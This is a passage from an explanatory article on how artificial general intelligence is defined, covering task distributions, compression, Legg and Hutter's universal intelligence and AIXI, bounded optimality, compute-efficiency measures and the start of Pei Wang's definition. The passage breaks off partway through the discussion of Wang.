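# Resource-Bounded and Functional Definitions of Artificial General Intelligence

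## What a definition of general intelligence has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can handle a wide range of tasks, usually the range that people can handle, rather than just one, such as playing chess. Definitions differ on how wide the range must be, how well the system must perform, and how much computing power and training data it may use, so the same system can meet one definition and not another.

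### Origin of the term

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about the arms races that new technologies might set off. Gubrud meant systems that match or exceed the human brain "in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can take a person's place in almost any phase of industrial or military operations, from running a mine to planning a battle. The criterion was whether they could replace people in such work, so they did not have to be conscious or designed like a brain.

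Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book and wanted a title less provocative than "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls emailing friends for suggestions and getting "artificial general intelligence" from Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind. Few people had noticed Gubrud's earlier use of the term, which came to light a few years later. Goertzel liked that the term echoed the "g factor", psychologists' name for the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. But the word "general" bothered him because every real system is better at some kinds of problem than at others.

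The question of what counts as AGI spread beyond the research community when company heads began to make claims about it. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of an "AGI era". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither statement came with a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no test is generally accepted. AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, as Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, but by others, today's systems still lack essential faculties.

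OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also depended on the term AGI, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on why people still hesitate to call GPT-6 AGI. If OpenAI's board declared that AGI had been achieved, Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology, but the original contract never specified what AGI was. In April 2026 the two companies replaced this trigger with fixed dates.

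### Five things to fix

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "this system is AGI" is an unfinished sentence. The finished form is a statement $\text{AGI}(A \mid \mathcal{T}, \mu, \Pi, B)$ about a system $A$, together with numerical thresholds. Its parts correspond to five choices:

- The tasks, $\mathcal{T}$. Gubrud counted industrial and military work. Someone else might count school examinations or unfamiliar video games.
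- The weights, $\mu$, which fix how much each task matters. Tasks and weights together make up the task distribution.
- The score, $\Pi$, which turns an attempt at a task into a number.
- The resource budget, $B$: the compute, memory, running time, data or energy that the system may use. Majumdar also counts calls to outside tools.
- The threshold, the score above which the verdict is "AGI". "Human level" does not settle it, Majumdar objects, since people differ from one another and no standard set of tasks or resources exists on which to compare them.

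The weights a definition gives to tasks can decide whether a system counts as AGI. Suppose a definition lets a system fail on 5 per cent of tasks by weight. Majumdar shows that giving more than 5 per cent of the weight to a single task the system fails would overturn a favourable verdict. Majumdar calls the necessary shift "arbitrarily small", but the proof does not support this. A system that fails on only 1 per cent of tasks by weight keeps its verdict until about 4 per cent of the weight moves to tasks it fails. The result still means that a claim of AGI is a claim about one task distribution and others close to it.

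Leaving out the budget is a more serious flaw. If each extra half-move of lookahead multiplies a brute-force chess program's work by six, the program can look at least nine half-moves further with a year per move than with a second, because a year contains about 31.5 million seconds. If the threshold is a match win against the world champion, then on a slow enough computer the program fails with one second per move and passes with one year, even though the program, opponent, scoring and threshold are unchanged. With no limit, the test becomes trivial, because chess is a finite game and a short program that follows every line of play to its end never makes a mistake.

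A resource budget can cover training as well as the computation a system uses during a task. A limit on a game-playing program's thinking time per move does not restrict how many games it studied beforehand. A definition that limits only one resource gives developers an incentive to use the others freely.

### Two families of definition, and two kinds of answer

A resource-bounded definition judges a system relative to its resource budget. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher whom Musser interviewed, applies this kind of standard when he complains that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the whole Internet or use vast computing power for the simplest query. A functional definition judges a system by what it can do, regardless of how it works internally. Gubrud's definition is mostly functional, because it counts a machine as generally intelligent if it can run the factory.

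The families overlap. Majumdar's scheme is based only on outward behaviour but also includes an explicit budget, and every practical test has some time limit, even if the definition doesn't state one. But if two systems earn the same score and one used a thousand times more compute, a purely functional definition treats them as equals, while a resource-bounded definition can rank them far apart.

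Definitions also differ in whether they provide a measure, which places systems on a scale, or a criterion, which a system either meets or doesn't. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is a measure. It is an agent's average reward over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more, and no score is defined as AGI. Adding a threshold turns a measure into a criterion, but the measure gives no reason to choose one threshold over another. Goertzel told Musser that the human level "is an arbitrary point". Two people can therefore agree on all of a system's scores and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

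A single scale can also fail to separate breadth from skill. Musser contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that those early models were already AGI, because the set of things one could ask of them was open-ended. The result also depends on how a definition combines scores. A system with a perfect score on 90 per cent of tasks by weight and zero on the rest averages 0.9. Majumdar's alternative to the average is the highest score that a system reaches on all but a fixed share of tasks. By that measure, the same system gets zero if the permitted share is 5 per cent and full marks if it is 10 per cent.

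### Prediction and compression

Several resource-bounded definitions grade a system by how well it compresses data. Compression is relevant to intelligence because compressing data and predicting it are the same problem.

Suppose a sender and a receiver share a model that assigns probabilities to whatever comes next. An efficient code uses few bits for likely events and many for unlikely ones, and the ideal code length for an event with probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits. A fair coin flip takes 1 bit. If the model gives an event a probability of 0.9, encoding the outcome takes 0.15 bits when the event happens and 3.32 bits when it doesn't. If those probabilities are right, the average is 0.47 bits. Misplaced confidence makes the code longer, so applying the same 0.9 forecast to a fair coin takes 1.74 bits per flip on average.

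Arithmetic coding comes close to the ideal total length over a long sequence, even though no single message can be 0.15 bits long. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the string "AIXI". The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The model gives the first letter, A, a probability of 0.45, so the coder keeps the part from 0 to 0.45. After an A, the letter I has probability 0.6, and the coder narrows the interval to between 0.09 and 0.36, a width of 0.27, which is the product of the two probabilities. Each further letter shrinks the interval in the same way, and at the end the coder sends a binary number that lies inside it. Identifying an interval of width $w$ takes roughly $-\log_2 w$ bits. The receiver runs the same model to reconstruct the intervals and recover the letters.

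Multiplying probabilities means adding their logarithms, so the code length of a whole text is the sum of the costs of its parts. Call the tokens of a text (its words or pieces of words) $t_1$ to $t_n$. The model predicts each one from those before it, and by the formula in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) the total comes to roughly

$$-\log_2 p(t_1) - \log_2 p(t_2 \mid t_1) - \cdots - \log_2 p(t_n \mid t_1 \ldots t_{n-1}).$$

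Developers train language models to make this same quantity small, so ordinary training is already training in compression.

Any compressor can also be turned into a predictor by assigning each string the probability $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its compressed length in bits, and rescaling so that the probabilities of the possible continuations add up to one. If adding an "e" to a text lengthens the compressed file by 3 bits and adding a "q" lengthens it by 6, the predictor assigns "e" eight times the probability of "q".

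Delétang and colleagues tested how well this extends to different kinds of data. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model trained mainly on text, compressed image patches to 43.4 per cent of their size and recorded speech to 16.4 per cent, compared with 58.5 and 30.3 per cent for the specialised formats PNG and FLAC. The Chinchilla figures exclude the size of the model, which the receiver also needs. Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9 per cent of its size, or to 1,408.9 per cent when the model's own 14 gigabytes were counted. A definition also has to state whether the model's size counts, though this matters less as the data grow.

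### Kolmogorov complexity

Code length depends on the model. Kolmogorov complexity nearly removes that dependence by allowing every possible program. It defines the complexity of a string as the length of the shortest program that outputs it. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) contrasts a string of one million 1s, which can be described as "one million ones", with the record of a million coin tosses, which will probably need about a million bits. Changing the programming language changes a string's complexity by at most a constant that does not depend on the string.

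Most strings resemble the coin tosses because there are too few short programs to produce them all. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) cites a bound showing that the chance that a random string has a program at least 10 bits shorter than itself is at most 1 in 512.

No algorithm can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a larger program could use it to go through all strings in order of length and print the first whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. The larger program would need only the algorithm, a loop and the number one billion, which takes ten digits to write. If it were shorter than a billion bits, it would print a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. If the algorithm were longer, replacing the billion with a large enough number would produce the same contradiction.

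Any compressor gives an upper bound on a string's complexity, but proving that no shorter program produces the string would mean checking every shorter program. Some keep running, and no general method can determine whether they will ever finish. A limit on running time solves this problem, because any program that has not finished by the deadline is excluded. The search is then finite, though usually far too long to carry out.

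### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, show that a definition can fail to distinguish between learners if it avoids choosing weights by treating all possible tasks alike. In the version that Lattimore and Hutter give, a learner sees labels for some items and must guess the rest. All learners have the same error rate when it is averaged uniformly over every possible labelling, and with two labels that rate is 50 per cent.

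A case with four items shows why. A learner sees three of them, all labelled 1. Only two labellings of the full set fit what it has seen, one with a 1 for the fourth item and one with a 0. Uniform weighting makes these equally likely, so the three labels don't help the learner predict the fourth. Lattimore and Hutter compare this to saying that, after a thousand years of blue skies, tomorrow's sky is as likely to be green as blue.

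The theorem rules out a learner that beats the others when every conceivable task counts equally, but a learner could still do well across all the tasks anyone is likely to meet. Equal weighting puts nearly all the weight on labellings that look random and contain nothing to learn. Goldblum and colleagues found that real datasets are highly compressible and that neural networks tend to favour simple patterns, even outside the field they were designed for. Networks built for images generalised well on tables of airline delays and advertising clicks. Lattimore and Hutter proved that a learner can beat chance on average if simpler problems get more weight, although they call this result extremely weak.

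Wolpert agrees that real problems are not uniformly distributed, but does not think this settles the matter. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) argues that preferring one learner still rests on an assumption about how problems and learners fit together, which nobody has formalised. Without that assumption, picking the method that did worst on held-out data works as well as picking the best. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) argues that postulating any distribution over learning situations, including the uniform one, requires a reason. A definition of AGI does not need to resolve this dispute, but it does need to state a task distribution. Its author can defend that choice by pointing to the tasks people care about, without proving that the universe favours simple ones.

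The theorem also comes up in arguments over whether general intelligence exists. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) doubt that even humans are truly general and want AI research to aim for specialised superhuman skill, as they argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. One of them, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, had already clashed in public with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis conceded that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but replied that a general architecture can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. This defence removes the limits on resources, so it proves as little as the chess program with unlimited time per move. Two systems that could both learn everything eventually may differ enormously in what they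 can learn by next year on the machines they have.

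## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, and versions with a compute limit

Universal intelligence is a mathematical measure of how well an agent achieves goals across all the environments that a computer could simulate. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then formalized each part mathematically. Their measure avoids the no-free-lunch problem by giving simple environments more weight than complex ones. It puts no limit on how much computation the agent may use. Other researchers have proposed standards that do limit it, and these can reverse the ranking of two systems.

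### The formula

At each step, an agent chooses an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two coins will land heads, sees the result, and wins a dollar if it guessed right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count may find a better guess. The reward replaces instructions, so the set-up works for dogs as well as programs.

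The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

- $E$ is the set of environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Coin tosses qualify, because a program can calculate their probabilities even though it cannot predict each toss.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. The environment's own schedule of rewards determines how much it matters to succeed early, so the formula needs no separate setting for patience.
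- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a "reference machine", a universal computer that someone has to choose in advance.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of description.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test shows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10, although the polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also produces those four numbers and continues with 58. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents that prefer the simplest explanation, at least on average. This preference can fail, as in their example of a questioner who points to one $10 note after another and hands each over if the player answers "yes", but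 shoots the player for saying "yes" to the thirteenth. Legg and Hutter still call "yes" the more intelligent answer, given what the player knows.

Complexity here means the complexity of the environment, which can differ from its difficulty. For example, an elaborate environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy.

Under these weights, narrow skill adds almost nothing to an agent's score. If describing chess took 1,000 bits, its weight would be about $10^{-301}$, and perfect play would add at most that much to the total. Legg and Hutter compare IBM's chess computer Deep Blue with a very simple learner, which keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action and usually repeats the action with the best rewards. They rank the simple learner above Deep Blue because it exploits some regularity in almost every environment. A learner that remembers two steps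 ranks higher than one that remembers a single step, and one that also plans two steps ahead ranks higher still. They argue for these rankings from the form of the equation, without calculating any scores.

A toy version with three environments makes the sum concrete. Suppose their descriptions take 1, 2 and 3 bits, so that they weigh 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A earns 0.9 in the simplest environment, 0.2 in the next and 0.1 in the most complex. Agent B earns 0.6 in each. Then

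$$\Upsilon(A) = 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.0125 = 0.5125, \qquad \Upsilon(B) = 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.525.$$

B scores slightly higher than A overall. It does three times as well in the second environment and six times as well in the third, but A's advantage in the simplest environment nearly offsets both.

### AIXI

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible universal intelligence. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) assumes unlimited computation and presents AIXI as a definition of the problem that AI research is trying to solve.

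Before its first action, AIXI gives every computable environment the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ and combines them all into one mixture:

$$\xi = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, \mu.$$

After each observation it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each environment's weight by the probability that the environment gave to that observation. Suppose only two environments are possible, with complexities of 1 and 3 bits, so their initial weights are 0.5 and 0.125. If the simpler one gave the first observation a probability of 0.1 and the other gave it 0.9, the products are 0.05 and 0.1125. The more complex environment now has 69 per cent of the total, because the evidence outweighed the simpler one's higher initial weight.

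To choose an action, AIXI works through every possible sequence of future actions and observations and takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the updated mixture. It needs no separate rule for when to explore. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that an exploratory action gets a high value whenever what it reveals is likely to bring more reward later. Once AIXI is certain enough about its environment, it stops exploring.

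An agent's universal intelligence equals its expected reward in the mixture $\xi$, and AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises that reward, so it gets the top score by construction. Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had designed to match AIXI's equations. AIXI has the best average, but other agents can beat it in particular environments. For example, in the game with the $10 notes, an agent that always answers "no" survives the thirteenth question.

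AIXI also cannot represent itself, or another AIXI, as part of the world, because it considers only computable environments and no computer can run AIXI. Genewein and colleagues point to a 2025 extension of the theory that lets universal agents reason about one another.

### A score that nobody can calculate

No algorithm computes $K$ for every environment, so nobody can work out an agent's exact universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test, and they compare it with the definition of randomness. A random sequence has no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so statisticians check for many common ones. If mathematicians had defined randomness as passing a fixed list of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Defining intelligence by a fixed set of benchmarks would have the same weakness.

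This defends the definition, but anyone who wants to measure a system still needs an approximation. Legg and Hutter suggest generating environment programs at random, running the agent in each, and weighting the results by program length. To replace $K$ they propose a measure that counts running time as well as length, such as Levin's Kt complexity:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) + \log_2 \tau(p)\},$$

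where $\ell(p)$ is the length in bits of a program $p$ that outputs $x$, and $\tau(p)$ is the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time costs one bit. A 100-bit program that runs for about a million steps ($2^{20}$) costs 120 bits, while a 110-bit program that produces the same output in 32 steps costs 115 and is the simpler of the two. A computer can calculate Kt, because the best program found so far sets a deadline for all the others.

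Replacing $K$ with Kt would make the weights computable and make slow environments count for less, but it would put no limit on the agent's own computation.

### The choice of reference machine

A program that is short in one programming language may be longer in another, and even a small difference in length can change the ranking of two agents. If describing the third environment in the toy example takes 4 bits instead of 3 on a different reference machine, the environment's weight falls from 1/8 to 1/16. Agent A then scores 0.50625 and agent B 0.4875, so A now wins even though neither agent has changed.

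Legg and Hutter (2007) knew of this problem but expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents as long as the reference machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that in general the effect can be drastic. They constructed reference machines that make AIXI follow almost any policy, including bad ones.

Leike and Hutter can make AIXI always guess zero heads in the coin game by designing a machine on which one environment has a very short description. That environment behaves normally while the agent follows this policy, but never gives any reward after the first departure from it. With suitable settings, AIXI assigns this environment a probability of 99 per cent. The probability never falls, because an agent that has not departed from the policy cannot distinguish this environment from the normal one. Any other guess therefore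 has an expected value below 0.01. Guessing zero heads wins a quarter of the time with fair coins, so AIXI keeps doing it for ever, even though its observations show that one head comes up twice as often.

A system that only predicts does not have this problem. It observes the next symbol regardless of its prediction, so a bad choice of machine causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. An agent observes only the consequences of the actions it takes, so a sufficiently pessimistic starting assumption can keep it from ever collecting evidence against that assumption.

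The result also applies to the universal intelligence measure. Leike and Hutter showed that the reference machine can be chosen to bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, or to bring any given computable policy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They concluded that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory.

The machines in these proofs are contrived, and a defender of the measure could try to rule them out. Another machine from the same paper scrambles the agent's actions so that nothing it does within its lifetime matters, but that machine has no program shorter than the lifetime, which is plainly unnatural. It is harder to define "natural" in general. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, considers accepting only machines that a short program can simulate on some standard machine, but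 someone would still have to choose the standard machine. The proofs do not show that sensible machines disagree much about real systems, but they do mean that a universal intelligence score is incomplete without specifying the machine used.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) explicitly chooses a language model as the machine, so the program is a prompt. The prompt's complexity is its code length under the model, given what the test-taker has already seen, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens the model processes in carrying it out. This is a version of Kt in which ideas that are common in human writing have low complexity. For example, the prompt "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" explains a list that begins "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". The prompt has low complexity, but on a bare-bones computer the same rule would need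 a program containing a map.

The paper updates the C-test, which Hernández-Orallo helped develop in 1998 and which used letter series on a minimal computer. Both versions reject a question if two rules of similar complexity give different answers. For example, the series a, b, b, c, c could continue with c if each letter appears once more than the one before, or with d if every letter after the first appears twice. Rejecting such questions also makes the test less sensitive to the choice of machine, as Legg and Hutter noted about the original.

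Hernández-Orallo gave a first set of questions to twelve language models. The models did worse on questions with a higher Kt (rank correlation −0.79), and their measured abilities had a correlation of 0.76 with a general capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI. A reference model with only 14 billion parameters was enough to produce these results, and the method can generate and check questions that the strongest models cannot yet answer. However, the scale is no longer neutral, because it depends on one model and on the culture in its training text. Legg and Hutter's complaint about the original C-test also applies, since a test-taker that only continues sequences never has to act in an environment that responds.

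### Worlds that do not concern anyone

Most computable environments are unlike any that a person or a useful machine will ever meet. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's average performance over all of them may therefore be a poor guide to what it can do in this world. They consider restricting the set to tasks of current or future human interest. A strict restriction would invalidate many of the theorems about AIXI, and any restriction introduces strong assumptions about what matters. They also mention a softer version, which would keep every environment but use a different reference machine, such as one on which the interesting environments have short descriptions.

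The softer version would make the choice of machine a useful way to adjust the measure. It would also give up one of the main attractions of the original measure, which Legg and Hutter presented as free of bias towards any culture or species. If people choose the machine to give human concerns more weight, the universal formula encodes a task distribution that they have picked on other grounds.

Others object to the principle behind the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The disagreement resembles the one over the no-free-lunch theorems. Legg and Hutter can reply that the weights must be unequal, since equal weights can't be spread over infinitely many environments, but this doesn't show that the weights should halve with each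 additional bit of complexity.

### Google DeepMind's scale from AGI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, use universal intelligence as a continuous scale with three landmarks. AGI is about as intelligent as a single human, meaning that it reaches the median person's level on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) lies well above that and would have to outperform large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. For example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and a superintelligence that does better in perhaps a tenth of the time. AIXI is the upper end of the scale, which real systems can approach but not reach.

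Since the scale is continuous, Genewein and colleagues see no need for exact thresholds, only for a large gap between AGI and ASI. They also say they do not use the score literally. No one has calculated it for a person or a language model, and AGI's place on the scale comes from a comparison with people. The formula contributes the idea of a single ordering and a theoretical maximum.

Human-level performance on cognitive tasks may not correspond to any particular universal intelligence score. Legg and Hutter observed in 2007 that much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the human senses, and wondered whether people would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms. A system might match the median person at most office work and still score far above or below that person across all computable environments. The report therefore defines AGI functionally,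 though the scale behind the definition comes from the theory of AIXI.

AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts without data, so Genewein and colleagues say it should be compared with a model's architecture and training procedure together. A comparison with a trained model should first give AIXI the same training data. Genewein and colleagues also expect real systems to have uneven abilities. Current models already exceed people in many respects, so the first system to reach the human median on most tasks will be superhuman at many of them, and a single score would hide this unevenness.

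### AIXItl: a budget for the competitors

Legg and Hutter deliberately left limits on computation out of their definition, because people do not normally judge intelligence by the resources it uses. But Hutter had already designed a version of AIXI with such limits, called AIXItl, where $t$ limits computing time per step and $l$ limits program length. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) roughly describes AIXItl as searching at each step through all programs that are no longer than $l$ and run within $t$, and using the shortest one that maximises its expected reward. Hutter's construction uses a formal proof system to exclude programs that overstate the reward they will earn.

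Hutter proved that AIXItl is effectively more intelligent than any other agent within the limits $t$ and $l$. AIXItl itself needs computing time on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ per step, because the number of candidate programs doubles with each bit of length. If $l$ is 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, there are around $10^{30}$ candidates. At a millisecond each, a single action would take about $4 \times 10^{19}$ years, billions of times the age of the universe.

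AIXItl can therefore run on a computer in principle, but the limits $t$ and $l$ in its name apply only to the agents it competes with. AIXItl itself can take up to $2^l$ times as long per step. On a machine that allows only time $t$ per step, it would run out of time before acting. Its guarantee does not establish which program does best when every program has to run on the same machine.

### Bounded optimality: the best program for a given machine

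In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian argue that no real machine can meet the usual ideal of rationality, which is to always take the action with the highest expected value, because working out the best action takes time. A chess program that follows every line of play to its end may take $10^{50}$ times too long, so it would lose on time before choosing a move.

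They move the choice from actions to programs. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that runs on the same machine does better on average in the same environments. For a machine $M$ and a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$, this is

$$p_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{p \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(p, M, \mathbf{E}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that $M$ can run and $V$ is the average value of the results, including the effects of any delay. A personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about 67 million bits, which allows 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. At least one of these must have the best expected results in tournament chess. Nobody knows which, but it exists, so the standard is one that some program actually meets.

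For simpler tasks, Russell and Subramanian could find the best program and prove that it was the best. Suppose a machine has three procedures for reaching a decision. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and their answers are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline falls at random within the next 10 seconds. The 7-second procedure finishes in time only 30% of the time, so running it alone is worth 0.21 on average. The 5-second procedure finishes in time half the time and is worth 0.25, which no sequence of the three can beat. The best program changes on a machine twice as fast, because the slowest procedure then takes only 3.5 seconds and is worth 0.455, while the middle one is worth 0.375.

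Russell and Subramanian's main example is a simulated mail sorter. The machine reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It has to do this before the next letter arrives, which happens at an unpredictable time. The designers can choose from 40 neural networks, with running times from 1 to 40 units. Slower networks are more accurate, but the gains diminish rapidly. Russell and Subramanian's algorithm finds the best sequence of networks to run, rather than the single network with the best balance of speed and accuracy. A fast network runs first, so that some answer is available if the next letter comes early, and slower ones then improve on it. If no network has finished when the next letter arrives, the current letter goes to a reject bin.

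At the most productive speed, about six letters a minute, the best sequence performed about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became more irregular. An agent facing unpredictable demands benefits from having several responses ready, some quick and crude and others slow and careful.

Finding the exact best program is hopeless for most tasks, and a slightly faster chip might change the answer. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program $p$ meets it if there is some constant $k$ such that

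$$V^*(p, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \geq V^*(p', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

for every rival program $p'$ and every level of complexity $n$ above some minimum. Here $kM$ is the same machine made $k$ times faster, or with $k$ times the memory, and $V^*$ is the result in the worst environment of complexity $n$. In other words, the program needs only a fixed amount of extra hardware to match every rival, however complex the environment becomes. Computer scientists make a similar allowance when they compare sorting algorithms by how their running times grow and ignore constant factors.

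Under the looser standard, one program can serve many deadlines. The program runs the best procedure for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then for 4, 8 and so on, and gives the best answer it has when time runs out. The earlier runs together take less time than the last one, so they at most double the total time. Rounding the true deadline up to the next power of two can double it again. On a machine four times as fast, the program therefore does at least as well as one designed for the actual deadline. In the mail-sorting simulation, the program had higher accuracy and throughput at every arrival rate tested.

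The definition puts no upper limit on $k$, however, so a program that needs a machine a billion times faster still qualifies. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with a program that qualifies "unless $k$ were enormous".

Bounded optimality has a different gap as a definition of AGI, because a program can be bounded-optimal without being general. The program in a thermostat, for example, may well be the best possible one for its tiny chip and single task. Bounded optimality describes how well a program uses a machine, not how much the machine can do. A definition of general intelligence based on it would also have to specify a wide range of environments and a minimum level of performance, which are most of the choices that a functional definition requires.

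### Performance per unit of compute

Goertzel includes the budget in the score itself, in two stages. He first replaces the weights $2^{-K}$ with any distribution over environments and goals that suits the purpose, and calls the resulting average "pragmatic general intelligence". He then divides by the resources used, to get "efficient pragmatic general intelligence":

$$\Pi_{\text{Eff}}(\pi) = \sum_{s} w_s\, V^{\pi}_s \sum_{Q} \frac{\eta_s(Q)}{Q}.$$

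In this shortened notation, a situation $s$ consists of an environment, a goal and a period of time. Its weight $w_s$ is the weight of the environment times the weight of the goal in that environment, or zero if the period is not a sensible length for judging the goal. $V^{\pi}_s$ is how well the agent achieves the goal in that period, and $\eta_s(Q)$ is the probability that it uses $Q$ units of resources in doing so. Goertzel combines time, memory and energy into the single number $Q$, which requires a way to convert between them, but the formula does not include one.

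Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave an informal version of the same idea in 2008 when he described intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Optimization" means steering the world towards outcomes that rank high among all possible ones. Yudkowsky measures it in bits, so reaching an outcome in the top 1/1,024 takes 10 bits. "Cross-domain" excludes a chess computer, and "efficient" excludes a system that succeeds only by trying everything.

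The two agents from the toy example show how much the treatment of resources matters. Suppose A uses 1 unit of compute in each environment and B uses 10, and an agent earns nothing in an environment where it needs more compute than the cap allows.

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No budget | 0.5125 | 0.525 | B |
| Score per unit of compute | 0.5125 | 0.0525 | A |
| Cap of 5 units | 0.5125 | 0 | A |
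| Cap of 10 units | 0.5125 | 0.525 | B |

Without a compute limit, B ranks higher because its score is slightly higher. Per unit of compute, A's score is almost ten times B's. Under a hard cap of less than 1 unit, neither agent scores at all. A wins if the cap is at least 1 unit but less than 10, and B wins if it is 10 or more.

Dividing by compute can make a nearly useless program the most intelligent of the three. An agent C that earns only 0.1 in each environment but uses a hundredth of a unit of compute has a total of 0.0875, or 8.75 per unit, about seventeen times A's result. A cap avoids this, since an agent within the limit gains nothing by using less compute, but someone then has to justify the cap. Goertzel mentions a third possibility, treating performance and each kind of resource use as separate objectives. None of the three agents would then be better than another on every objective,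 because each one that scores higher also uses more compute. This describes the trade-off accurately but gives no overall ranking.

Efficiency is also separate from breadth. Goertzel measures breadth as the entropy of an agent's weighted results across different situations, which is highest when the results are spread evenly. In the toy example, A gets 88 per cent of its total from the simplest environment and has a breadth of 0.62 bits, compared with 1.38 bits for B. A is more efficient but narrower, so someone who wants a definition of *general* intelligence might still prefer B.

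All these calculations treat an agent's compute use as fixed, but it depends on what the agent has learned or stored beforehand. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) accounts for this with a measure of how much extra input a system needs, starting from its current state, to reach a required level of performance within a given amount of work. A stored intermediate result can reduce that input, or make it possible to reach a target that previously took too much work. If agent B could cut its compute use from 10 units to 4 by preparing in advance, it would also win under the 5-unit cap, by 0.525 to 0.5125, provided that the cap did not count the preparation.

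## Wang's definition: adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its environment when it has "insufficient knowledge and resources" for the problems it faces. He first published this definition in 1995 and defends it in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019). The definition makes scarcity part of what intelligence means, whereas dividing a score by compute, or capping the compute, adds a budget to a performance measure that would make sense without one.

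A system has sufficient knowledge for a problem if it has a procedure that solves the problem perfectly. It has sufficient resources if it has what it needs to run that procedure, mainly enough computing time. A system with both only has to run the procedure, and Wang sees no reason to call that intelligence.

### Finite, real-time and open

Wang breaks the shortage down into three conditions, which together he calls the Assumption of Insufficient Knowledge and Resources:

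- The system is finite. Its speed and memory stay roughly constant, and it has to manage them itself. A computer with a full disk fails this condition if the user has to decide what to delete, an example from *Intelligence under restriction*, a section of Wang's book *A General Theory of Intelligence*.
- It works in real time. New tasks can arrive at any moment, and each has a deadline or at least some urgency, so a correct answer may be worthless if it comes too late. An ordinary algorithm that needs three seconds gives the user nothing after two seconds and nothing extra after seven.
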